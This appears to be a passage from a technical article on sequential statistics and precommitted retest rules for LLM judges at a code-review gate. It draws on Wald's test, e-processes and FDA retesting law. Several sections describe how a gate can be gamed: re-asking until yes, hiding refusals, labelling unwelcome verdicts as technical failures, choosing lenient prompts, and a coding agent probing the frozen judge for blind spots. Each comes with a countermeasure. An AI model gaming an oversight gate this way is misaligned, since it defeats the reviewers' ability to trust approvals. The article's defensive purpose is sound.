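Suppose a company runs an A/B test on two equally good versions of a web page. The significance test has its stated 5% chance of a false finding only if the company runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If the company runs the test every day and stops the first time p falls below 0.05, the chance is higher, because a random fluctuation on any single day is enough to produce a false finding.

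Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969. The table's middle column gives their figures for normally distributed results, as listed in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978). The last column shows the any-yes rule for a gate with f = 5% and independent verdicts.

| Checks | False finding, testing all results so far each time | False yes, counting each verdict separately |
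|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 100% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The company's errors rise more slowly than those of someone who re-asks until yes, because it keeps its earlier data and a lucky day has to outweigh all the days before it. But they still rise. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study with 100 checks and got false findings 37.6% of the time, in line with the 1969 figure.

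The false-positive rate rises more slowly when each result is only a yes or a no. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a post on the blog Statistics in Seattle, simulates the 1969 paper's table for such data. With a check after every result, it gives a rate of about 17% after 50 results and 23% after 100. Counts move in whole steps, so the true error rate of each check is usually below 5%. For example, in a test of whether a coin is fair, the earliest possible significant result is six flips that all land the same way.

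With unlimited checks, a false finding is certain. When a study has grown to a hundred times its earlier size, the early data make up only 1% of the total, and the new test score has a correlation of 0.1 with the old one. Each hundredfold extension is therefore almost a fresh test, with roughly a 5% chance of a false finding, and an experimenter can keep extending the study until one occurs. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) calls this sampling to a foregone conclusion.

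Extra caution at each check may not be enough. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated experimenters who stopped only if p was below 0.05 and a sample-size calculator indicated that they had enough data. By 10,000 observations, their error rate was still more than twice the intended 5%.

One remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. McPherson showed in 1974 that for ten checks, a threshold of 1.07% at each keeps the overall error rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Pocock recommended much the same to cancer researchers. They needed the advice, since in a survey of 40 trials, 33 had analysed their results before the end, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none.

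### Wald's test

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) sets out the sequential probability ratio test, which doesn't need a fixed number of checks. Manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War.

For a gate, the tester keeps a likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier to judge a log entry, and updates it after each verdict. The tester accepts the item if the ratio rises to an upper boundary, A, rejects it if the ratio falls to a lower boundary, B, and otherwise asks again.

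Setting the acceptance threshold A to 1/α and the rejection threshold B to β is enough to keep the chance of accepting a bad item to at most α and the chance of rejecting a good one to at most β. (Wald's usual boundaries are slightly closer together, at (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α).) This works because any sequence of verdicts that ends in acceptance is at least A times as likely for a good item as for a bad one, so a good item's total chance of acceptance is at least A times a bad item's. No chance can exceed 1, so a bad item's chance of acceptance is at most 1/A. The same argument in reverse limits a good item's chance of rejection to B.

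The gate used throughout has t = 90% and f = 5%. If we allow 1% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, the boundaries are 100 and 0.05. Each yes multiplies the ratio by 18 (0.90/0.05), and each no by 0.105 (0.10/0.95).

- Two yeses give 324, so the tester accepts.
- Two noes give 0.011, so the tester rejects.
- One of each gives 1.9, so the tester asks again.

After one yes and one no, another yes brings the ratio only to 34, which is not enough to accept the item. In nearly every case, the item needs a lead of two yeses to be accepted and a lead of two noes to be rejected.

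If the verdicts are independent, this test accepts 0.28% of bad items and 98.8% of good ones. It averages 2.2 asks for a bad item and 2.4 for a good one. A fixed-size majority vote would need five verdicts on every item to beat both error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with error rates at least as low, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

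The proof covers only two precisely defined possibilities. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that the test never became widely used in clinical trials because it may continue without reaching a decision when the true effect lies between the two. This matters less for the gate, because each verdict changes the ratio so much. Items that the judge accepts about 44% of the time take the longest, and they need only about four asks on average.

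### Evidence that survives any stopping rule

If Wald's test rejects the work, an asker who believes in it will want to reopen the test. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that allows this. It starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the item is bad, the average value of the e-process when the asker stops is at most 1, whatever stopping rule the asker uses. *Ville's inequality* then implies that the chance that the evidence for a bad item ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the asking goes on.

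The running ratio for the gate is an e-process. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the judge saying yes. A yes multiplies the gambler's money by 18, and a no leaves 10.5 cents of each dollar. For a bad item, the average result of one bet is

0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × 0.105 = 1

so the game is fair. Suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching $100. If that happened more than 1% of the time, the gambler would finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

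The asker may therefore continue after a refusal, but must pay for it with extra yeses.

| Refusals so far | Evidence | Yeses in a row needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.000013 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.0000000016 | 9 |

The pipeline in the opening example merged its code after no, no, yes, when the evidence was 0.2, or 500 times below the threshold. Under the new rule it could have kept asking, and if the code was good, there was a 73% chance that the next three verdicts would be the three yeses it still needed. A good item that starts badly will always reach the threshold eventually, whereas a bad one has only about a 0.3% chance of ever reaching it if verdicts are independent.

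The asker must never reset the running total to 1. If the asker discards an unfavorable run and starts again, each full test counts as a single verdict, and one yes among them is enough for acceptance. A bad item that goes through Wald's test 100 times, with the total restarting at 1 each time, has a 24% chance of being accepted at least once. Hiding refusals from the calculation has the same effect as resetting the total.

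The freedom to stop at any time also makes a test more conservative. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-process produced false findings in only 2.2% of studies, although 5% was allowed. A test designed for exactly 100 checks could use the full 5% and would usually detect a real effect sooner.

### Items that reliably fool the judge

The game is fair only if a bad item has a 5% chance of a yes on every ask, whatever the judge returned before. Ville's inequality limits the chance that a bad item passes by luck, but it doesn't protect against an item that the judge tends to accept.

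Suppose the judge misreads a faulty change and accepts it 70% of the time. The bets then favour the gambler, and the evidence usually passes 100 within a handful of asks. The bets break even at an acceptance propensity of about 44%. In the earlier example, where a bad item's propensity averaged 5% and repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.5, about 4% of bad items were above that point. If the asker keeps going, the evidence for every one of those items will reach 100.

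Stopping at Wald's lower boundary hardly helps. In that example, the test would accept about 4.2% of bad items, which is four times the permitted rate and only slightly below the 5% accepted by asking once.

A team that has measured the correlation can build it into the ratio. The first yes still multiplies the ratio by 18. But after one yes, a bad item has a 52.5% chance of another, compared with 95% for a good item, so the second yes multiplies the ratio by only 1.8. It takes eight yeses in a row to reach 100, and about a quarter of good items won't get them. The 1% limit then holds for bad items on average, if the beta distribution describes them well, but not for each item separately.

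At a correlation of 0.9, roughly what the repeat test of auto mode implied, reaching 100 would take more than ten million yeses in a row. The answers already collected contain nearly all the evidence this judge can provide about that item, so further evidence has to come from another source, such as a different judge, a test that runs the code, or a person.

### Uses in AI evaluation

Most evaluators who use these methods want to test fewer cases without losing their guarantees. The mathematics also fits sampling many different questions better than asking one judge repeatedly about the same item, because answers to different questions are less likely to share a mistake.

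*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to the search for weak spots, which are types of input on which a system's accuracy falls below a target. The auditor can choose each new case based on earlier results. Each wrong answer raises the e-process, a running measure of the evidence that a weak spot exists, and each right answer lowers it. Once it reaches 20, the auditor can report a weak spot with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

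The researchers tested this on a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, ranging from 58% to 100% by category. With a target of 83%, a wrong answer in the worst category could multiply the evidence by 2.5 (0.42/0.17), and a right one by 0.7 (0.58/0.83). An auditor who sampled only that category would need about 17 cases on average for the evidence to reach 20. This fits the researchers' finding on another dataset, where an auditor who knew the weak spot could confirm it in 15 to 25 cases. Their automated auditor started without this information but learned to sample the weak categories more often.

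A second e-process measures the evidence that the auditor's strategy won't find a weak spot, so a system can also pass. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reach this verdict before the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance. The value of a pass also depends on how well the auditor searches. In their experiments, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a weak spot. These passes were statistically correct, because the same searches would have kept missing the weak spot, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the systems were robust.

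*CELEUS* (2026) addresses a more common task: estimating a model's average score with as few expensive labels as possible. A small model first predicts how the tested model did on every question. The evaluator then gets true labels for a few questions, favouring those where the prediction seems least reliable, and uses them to correct the estimate. An e-process gives a confidence interval that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it, so the evaluator can stop once the interval is narrow enough. The method needed 54% to 62% fewer labelled questions than competing methods, but the tested model still has to answer every question in the pool.

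The interval must also allow for the pool being a lucky or unlucky sample of possible questions. If the evaluator assigns half of a 5% error rate to this, the allowance is 4.7 percentage points either way for a pool of 1,000 questions and 1.5 points for 10,000. Labelling more of the same pool doesn't reduce this allowance.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) used the records of older models to predict which questions would be most informative about a new one, but on some datasets, picking questions at random did as well or better. One reason is that the predictions were sometimes wrong. Another is that if a rule almost never picks a certain question, its answer must be weighted heavily when it does come up. To keep the guarantee, the evaluator must then bet cautiously on every question, so the evidence builds up slowly.

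Leaderboards need protection against repeated checks because operators keep adding results and readers check the ranking after each update. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 9 of 20 runs of the whole benchmark, the ranking differed from the overall ranking. All the changes were among three closely matched models.

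The method declares one model better than another only when an e-process supports the claim, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. Ten models give 90 possible claims. To keep the chance of even one false claim below 5%, the method may require the e-process to reach as much as 1,800 for a single claim, instead of 20. Even so, it ranked 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs.

Those claims are about average scores on that benchmark, not scores on new questions. They also depend on the runs being independent, and Gao and colleagues point out that nobody can verify this from the scores alone. Two runs with different random seeds may still share a cache or a source of grading error. If a provider returned stored answers on the second run, the method would count the same evidence twice.

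### Does the stopping rule matter at all?

Many Bayesian statisticians think that a reader who has all the data can ignore the rule used to decide when to stop collecting it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) relies on this *stopping rule principle* to justify a tool that the UK AI Security Institute has released for ending evaluations early.

At a gate, a Bayesian needs only the prior odds and the likelihood ratio of the recorded verdicts, which for no, no, yes is 5 to 1 against the item being good. This holds whether the asker planned exactly three asks or meant to stop at the first yes. In both cases, the decision to stop depended only on verdicts the reader can already see, so given that record it is equally likely for a good item and a bad one, and it cancels out of the ratio.

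A *frequentist* judges a procedure by how often it goes wrong, and so does need to know when the asker planned to stop. A bad item has a 14% chance of getting at least one yes in three asks, but is certain to get one eventually if the asker never gives up. Both plans can produce the same record, although the first is fairly careful and the second is worthless.

In the earlier example, a developer tests a model until it looks 80% likely to be safe. Of the approved models, 80% are safe, but a quarter of all unsafe models are also approved. That quarter matches the limit given by Ville's inequality, because moving from even odds to 80% takes evidence of 4, and an unsafe model can reach 4 at most one time in four. A customer choosing among approved models may care most about the 80%, while a regulator trying to keep unsafe models off the market has more reason to care about the share of unsafe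 models that are approved.

The Bayesian answer also depends on its assumptions. The record must be complete, and the asker must not have stopped because of something the reader can't see, such as a bug report. The likelihoods must be right, including any correlation between verdicts, and so must the prior. Suppose a team assumes that half of all submissions are good and accepts an item when Wald's ratio reaches 100. If the team is right, about 0.3% of accepted items are bad, but if only one submission in a hundred is good, 22% of accepted items are bad.

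The disagreement is sharper over intervals. If a model's true accuracy is exactly 50%, an evaluator with no strong prior opinion who keeps testing will eventually get a 95% Bayesian interval that excludes 50%, for the same reason that unlimited significance tests always eventually produce a significant result. Bayesians reply that the interval is right 95% of the time on average over all the accuracies the prior allows. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know about one particular model and has reason to doubt the prior.

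Pilditch's tool reduces the problem by stopping when the estimate is precise, not when it is favourable. In nine test settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials, it would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%. The score changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions must be in random order and the results within each group must be interchangeable, so that an early batch of easy questions can't end the test too soon.

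A narrow interval can still miss the true value, though. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and notes that the tool guarantees a narrow interval, not a particular success rate.

Stopping once an estimate is precise enough can also favour a result with no successes when successes are rare. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task, starts with a flat prior, and stops when a 97% interval is less than 5 points wide. If every attempt fails, the evaluator can stop after 68 tries. A single success would prolong the test, but a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 50% chance of failing all 68. Pilditch's tool has a safeguard for this: when the measured rate is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times wider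 than it is. In this simple version, the evaluator would need 348 failures in a row to stop without seeing a success, and the same model has a 3% chance of producing them.

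## Retest rules written in advance

An e-process lets an asker continue for as long as they like, but someone has to know the judge's error rates and keep the running total. A simpler safeguard is a *precommitted* rule. Before seeing the first verdict, the team records how many times it will ask, how it will combine the answers and when it will stop. Drug manufacturers have used rules like this since the 1990s, because some of them used to retest failing batches until one sample passed.

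### Testing into compliance

A drug manufacturer tests samples from each batch before selling it. A typical test checks that the tablets contain between 90% and 110% of the dose on the label. According to BioPharm International, some companies retested a failing batch seven or eight times, hoping for one pass, then released the batch based on that result.

In 1992 the US government sued Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker, after Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors had criticised its testing for several years. Judge Wolin (1993) found in *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* that until recently Barr had released batches based on only some of its test results.

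By the time of the hearing, Barr had a written rule. If a test failed and the laboratory found no mistake, two other analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits, Barr released the batch. Wolin rejected this rule, even though other companies used it. It would pass a batch with results of 89%, 91% and 91%, which are too close to the limit to show which side the true value is on.

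The judge held that a company may retest only after it has begun to investigate the failure. Its written procedure must also specify when to stop testing and reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory. The judge set no number of retests, since that depends on the product and its history. In a footnote, the judge added that three passes out of four, or five out of six, would not outweigh a failure, but seven out of eight possibly would.

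The court ordered Barr to recall 12 of the 15 batches in dispute. One was a painkiller batch that Barr had released after it passed two retests. The court spared a batch of another drug that had failed two kinds of test, because Barr had investigated both failures thoroughly and weighed all the results.

The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) recommends a procedure for handling failing results, though it isn't legally binding. The analyst and a supervisor first look for a laboratory error, such as a faulty instrument or a wrong calculation. If they find one, a retest replaces the failing result, but the laboratory keeps the original and a written explanation. If they don't, the company begins a wider investigation, which may include retests. A procedure written in advance should set the maximum number of retests, and the company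 should not change that number in response to the results. Once it reaches the maximum, the company must reject an unsatisfactory batch or hold it for further investigation. A failing result with no documented cause still counts, however many retests pass.

The FDA also says that an analyst who knows something has gone wrong, such as a spilled sample, should record it at once and not finish the test just to see the result. Otherwise the analyst could keep a passing result and blame the spill for a failing one.

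### How far the comparison with AI judges goes

Using a pass to hide failures is the same basic mistake in a laboratory and in a code-review pipeline. Limiting retests matters even more with an AI judge, because another call may cost only a few cents.

The comparison fails because retests measure different things in the two cases. When a chemist retests a well-mixed sample, the results differ mainly because of measurement noise, so several retests can expose a freak result. The FDA gives the example of a batch that first tests at 89.5% and then seven times between 98.8% and 99.1%. If a full investigation finds nothing wrong, the company might reasonably release the batch.

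An AI judge that misreads an item once will probably misread it again. Suppose the gate used throughout (t = 90%, f = 5%) returns one no and seven yeses. If the verdicts are independent, they favour the item by about 64 million to 1. With a correlation of 0.5 and the beta distribution used earlier, they favour it by only 10 to 1, less than the 18 to 1 from a single yes on the first ask. Seven passes might be enough to accept a batch of tablets after one failure, but they are much weaker evidence for a code change.

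Looking for the cause of a failure is also different, because a chemist can re-examine the solution and the instrument, while a wrong verdict from a language model often leaves no physical trace. But an LLM judge's output can include a reason for its refusal, which a person can check against the code. A team can also check whether the judge received the whole file.

### Four ways to use up to three verdicts

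The table compares four rules for the same gate. Each cell gives the share of bad items the rule accepts, followed by the share of good ones.

| Rule | Independent verdicts | Correlation 0.5 | Every verdict repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ask | 5% / 90% | 5% / 90% | 5% / 90% |
| Any yes in three | 14.3% / 99.9% | 8.9% / 96.2% | 5% / 90% |
| Two of three | 0.7% / 97.2% | 4.3% / 91.2% | 5% / 90% |
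| All three | 0.01% / 72.9% | 1.8% / 82.7% | 5% / 90% |

If verdicts are independent, requiring two approvals out of three leads to fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong refusals than asking once. Requiring all three almost eliminates wrong approvals but refuses more than a quarter of good items. If every verdict repeats the first, the four rules accept the same items, and the extra calls are wasted.

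Repeated calls to one judge seem to lie towards the right of the table. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) repeatedly asked the same judges which of two answers was better. The correlation between a judge's errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. A beta distribution typically predicted the accuracy of these votes to within a percentage point, while assuming independence typically gave an error of 8 to 9 points.

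Three different judges should do better than three calls to the same judge. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If three judges had this gate's error rates and that correlation, a two-of-three vote would accept about 2.8% of bad items and 93.7% of good ones.

Adding judges brings diminishing returns. The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and the most accurate models shared even more of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families amounted to about two independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. If the judges are all lenient, a majority vote won't help much, and the minority veto that Jain and colleagues tested is a better choice.

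### A rule for the code-review gate

Here is a rule that the pipeline in the opening example could adopt.

| Part | What the rule states |
|---|---|
| Question | "Is this change safe to merge?", in a fixed prompt. The judge may answer yes, no or cannot tell |
| Judges | Three models from different developers, with exact versions and settings |
| Number of asks | One per judge |
| Combination | Two yeses accept the change and two noes reject it. Anything else goes to a person |
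| Technical failure | A timeout, a server error or an answer the software can't read. The system retries once with identical settings, then records "cannot tell" |
| New ask | Only after an edit that addresses the stated reason for refusal, or after someone other than the author has verified new evidence. After three rejected versions, a person takes over |
| Who counts | The merge system, which neither the author nor the coding agent can edit. A named reviewer who didn't write the change decides exceptions |
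| Log | Every call, including failed ones, with the time, versions, input, raw answer and verdict |

Without the limit on versions, an author could add a blank line and call the result a new change. If each version of a bad change had an independent 2.8% chance of acceptance, ten versions would get one through 25% of the time. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for generating content, similarly capped the number of changes its researchers could make to the system before its formal test, and they kept every failed attempt.

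### Fixing the judge and the prompt

An asker who can choose the judge and the prompt can choose a lenient pair. Writing the choice down beforehand doesn't prevent this if the asker has already tested the pair, and anyone can test a released model in private. To get around this in research, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to a prompt and settings, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards.

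Thomas and colleagues tested 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In the review task, the model decided whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when presumably none were. In the diary task, it decided which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, when the later day did about half the time. A combination counted as rigged on a model if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time. Of the combinations that were rigged on one model, 73.9% were not rigged on the next in the review task, and 72.7% were not in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues then preregistered the experiment, and 6 of 7 rigged combinations were not rigged on the next model.

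The published results provide a baseline for these figures. In the diary task, 24% of all usable pairings of a model with a prompt and settings crossed the 53% line. When a prompt and its settings had crossed it on one model, they crossed it on the next model 27% of the time. Searching for a prompt that worked on the current model therefore gave almost no advantage on the next one, which is the method's aim. In the review task, some advantage remained, with 26% crossing again compared with 12% of all pairings.

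The experiment may be weaker evidence of deliberate rigging than the headline suggests. With only 100 pairs of days, coin tosses would reach 53% about three times in ten, so many of the rigged results could have been luck. A prompt that makes every model lenient would still work after the change of model.

A team running a working gate can't wait for the next model, which took two weeks on average to arrive during the study. It can get similar protection by tuning the prompt on old code changes, freezing it, and applying it to changes written afterward. This works less well if a coding agent can query the frozen judge and learn which flaws it misses.

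The rule also has to specify the model precisely. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template for specifying time limits, retry limits and the exact model version, since a name like "GPT-4" can cover several versions.

### Technical failures

If askers can call an unwelcome verdict a technical failure, they can get around the limit on asks. The rule should therefore define a technical failure as something the software can detect without knowing whether the answer was yes or no.

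Real technical failures should also be rare. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of how instructions affect LLM judges, made 129,770 planned requests and allowed at most one retry. Only 27 answers remained unreadable. If a team logs several in every hundred refusals as "technical failures", someone should read those refusals.

The default verdict for an unreadable answer matters too. If 2% of answers are unreadable and the software treats them as yes, the gate's false-acceptance rate rises from 5% to 6.9%. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested debates between pairs of judges. Verdict accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points during the debate, but the software had counted any unreadable first answer as a vote for answer A. Because nobody had saved the raw answers, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate and how much from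 the default.

### "Cannot tell" verdicts

A judge that can only answer yes or no has to guess when the evidence is poor. Offering a third answer should help, but judges use it too rarely.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset whose annotators had labelled the evidence as conflicting. The models could answer "conflicting" or "not enough information". The prompt explained the "conflicting" label in detail, told them not to pick a side in such cases, and showed the label in use three times. They still picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. (Nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so some of these answers may have been reasonable.)

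When Xu asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side. A gate could use a separate question like this as a check. But when Xu had models break down the evidence before deciding, part of the improvement came from labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting.

Asking the judge how confident it is doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered legal questions, some of which had no correct option. When none of the options was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Ignoring answers below 90% confidence removed many of the mistakes, but a team needs labelled examples to find a threshold that works.

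Agreement within a panel may be a better signal. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used a panel to predict which version of a product would win an A/B test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the real result, the panel scored 0.14 on all cases and 0.29 on the half where its vote was least divided. The researchers tested four thresholds, so some of that gain may come from picking a good one. Requiring a unanimous vote left only a quarter of the cases and did no better.

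The rule must also stop the asker from retrying freely after a "cannot tell". Suppose a judge reviewing bad changes says yes 5% of the time, no 50% and "cannot tell" 45%. If the answers are independent and the asker repeats the question until the judge says yes or no, 9.1% of bad changes will get a yes.

### Abstention and human review

A judge that is unsure of its verdict may do better with more evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested a rule that allows exactly one retest. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, and the system measures the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities the judge gives to the possible verdicts. If the uncertainty is low enough, the verdict stands. If not, the system searches the web and asks again with the results added. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains.

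This differs from re-asking until yes because uncertainty triggers the second query, whether the first verdict was yes or no. The new verdict also rests on new evidence that the system fetches and the asker can't invent.

The researchers set the uncertainty limits using answers whose correctness they already knew. To have 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong, a fixed pair of limits must accept at least 59 verdicts on these answers with no mistakes, or at least 93 with one. In every combination of judge, dataset and target, the average error rate on new questions stayed at or below the target. The same was true in a smaller check three months later, when the web searches returned largely different pages.

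Under strict targets, however, the judges leave most cases undecided. With a target of 5%, they accepted between 0% and 21% of cases, depending on the judge and the dataset. With a target of 20%, they accepted many more, and the web search made a large difference. Qwen3-8B went from deciding 7% of one set of questions to 82%.

A team would need to adapt the method before using it at a gate. The target covers both wrong noes and wrong yeses, but a gate needs a separate limit on wrong yeses. The method also tries many pairs of limits and keeps the one that accepts the most cases, but the simple guarantee applies only to a pair chosen in advance. The researchers provide a stricter version that corrects for this search.

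The study didn't test the human review meant to handle the remaining cases. At a 5% target, people would have to review at least 79% of all items. Anthropic's testers got worse at spotting dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, so a rule that sends most items to a person may help very little. Abstention works best when it is rare enough for someone to read each case properly.

### When a fixed rule rejects good work

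Any rule that catches bad items will also reject some good ones, and an article in BioPharm International makes this complaint about the drug rules. If a company sets its limits so that 95% of results from good batches fall inside them, 5% will fall outside by chance, and an investigation will find no cause. The article argues that this gives laboratories a strong incentive to blame analysts for errors they didn't make.

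A gate can avoid that problem by collecting all three verdicts on every item from the start, so nobody has to explain away a single no before the other verdicts can count. A fixed rule also doesn't have to be harsh. With three different judges at the correlation of 0.21 used above, requiring two approvals out of three refuses about 6% of good items, compared with 10% for a single ask.

Some good items will still fail, so the rule needs to allow exceptions. Wolin said it was inappropriate to apply one rigid retesting rule to every situation, and the FDA lets a company release a batch after an unexplained failure if a full investigation supports the release. At the code-review gate, the named reviewer can approve a rejected change by writing down why the judges were wrong. The rejections stay in the log next to the explanation.

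The team may also experiment freely with a rejected change and keep querying the judge to find out why it refused, as long as none of the new verdicts can approve the change. The FDA similarly sets no limit on testing a rejected batch to find the cause, since those results can't reverse the rejection.

### Lenient rules

Writing a retest rule in advance makes its error rate predictable, but not necessarily low. "Ask up to ten times and accept the first yes" is a clear rule, but it still means re-asking until you get a yes. Barr had also written down its two-out-of-three rule.

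According to BioPharm International, some companies turned the judge's remark about seven passes into a standard "seven replicate rule", although it had no scientific basis. The right number of replicates depends on how much a particular test's results vary.

The remedy is to test the whole rule before adopting it. The team runs known bad changes through all three judges, the retries and the human review, and records how many get through. It should publish that figure with the rule. A manager can then see how many more bad changes a more lenient rule would let through, and an auditor can compare the figure with later results.

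### Rules rewritten after a failure

A team that dislikes a verdict can change the rule used to reach it. This is particularly easy with AI judges because their criteria are usually written in ordinary language, as *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) points out. Its researchers locked their predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts in a version-control system before collecting any data, so that any later edit would be visible. They would leave the original file unchanged even if they found a real flaw.

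Researchers can change even a strict plan after seeing results. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) tested an AI system that writes research papers. The plan called for five runs, not counting an earlier pilot, and ruled out excluding or repeating a run after seeing its result. After seeing the results of three of the five runs, the researchers amended the plan to count the pilot as the first run. They disclosed the change and its timing, so readers can assess the results with and without the pilot.

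A gate can have a stricter policy because new items keep arriving. If the team finds a flaw in its rule and amends it, the new version should apply only to changes submitted afterward. Otherwise, the author of a rejected change has a reason to look for flaws in the rule. The change that exposed the flaw can go to the named reviewer as an exception.

### Logs that nobody outside can read

Drug rules are enforceable partly because inspectors can read the laboratory's records. The FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993) tells them to compare analysts' notebooks with the official worksheets and to look for missing data. Inspectors had found test results on loose sheets of paper, from which analysts had copied only the good results. They had also found measurements on desk calendars.

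AI companies usually keep their retry logs private, and a finished result reveals little about the retries behind it. *Large Language Model Hacking* concludes that a manipulated analysis is virtually impossible to tell from an honest one afterward. The paper recommends registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

A company can prove that it hasn't changed its rule without opening its log. It first publishes a cryptographic hash of the rule, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If it later releases the rule, anyone can check that the two match. *Agreement Without Alignment* sealed its plan with a hash, but acknowledges that the plan was self-registered, not filed with an outside registry. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before the developers built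 the evaluation.

A hash shows that a plan wasn't changed, but it doesn't show how many plans there were. A company could hash ten plans in private, try them all and reveal only the one that led to its model's approval. This would be harder if an outside registry published every plan it received, or if an auditor could compare the log with the model provider's own count of calls.
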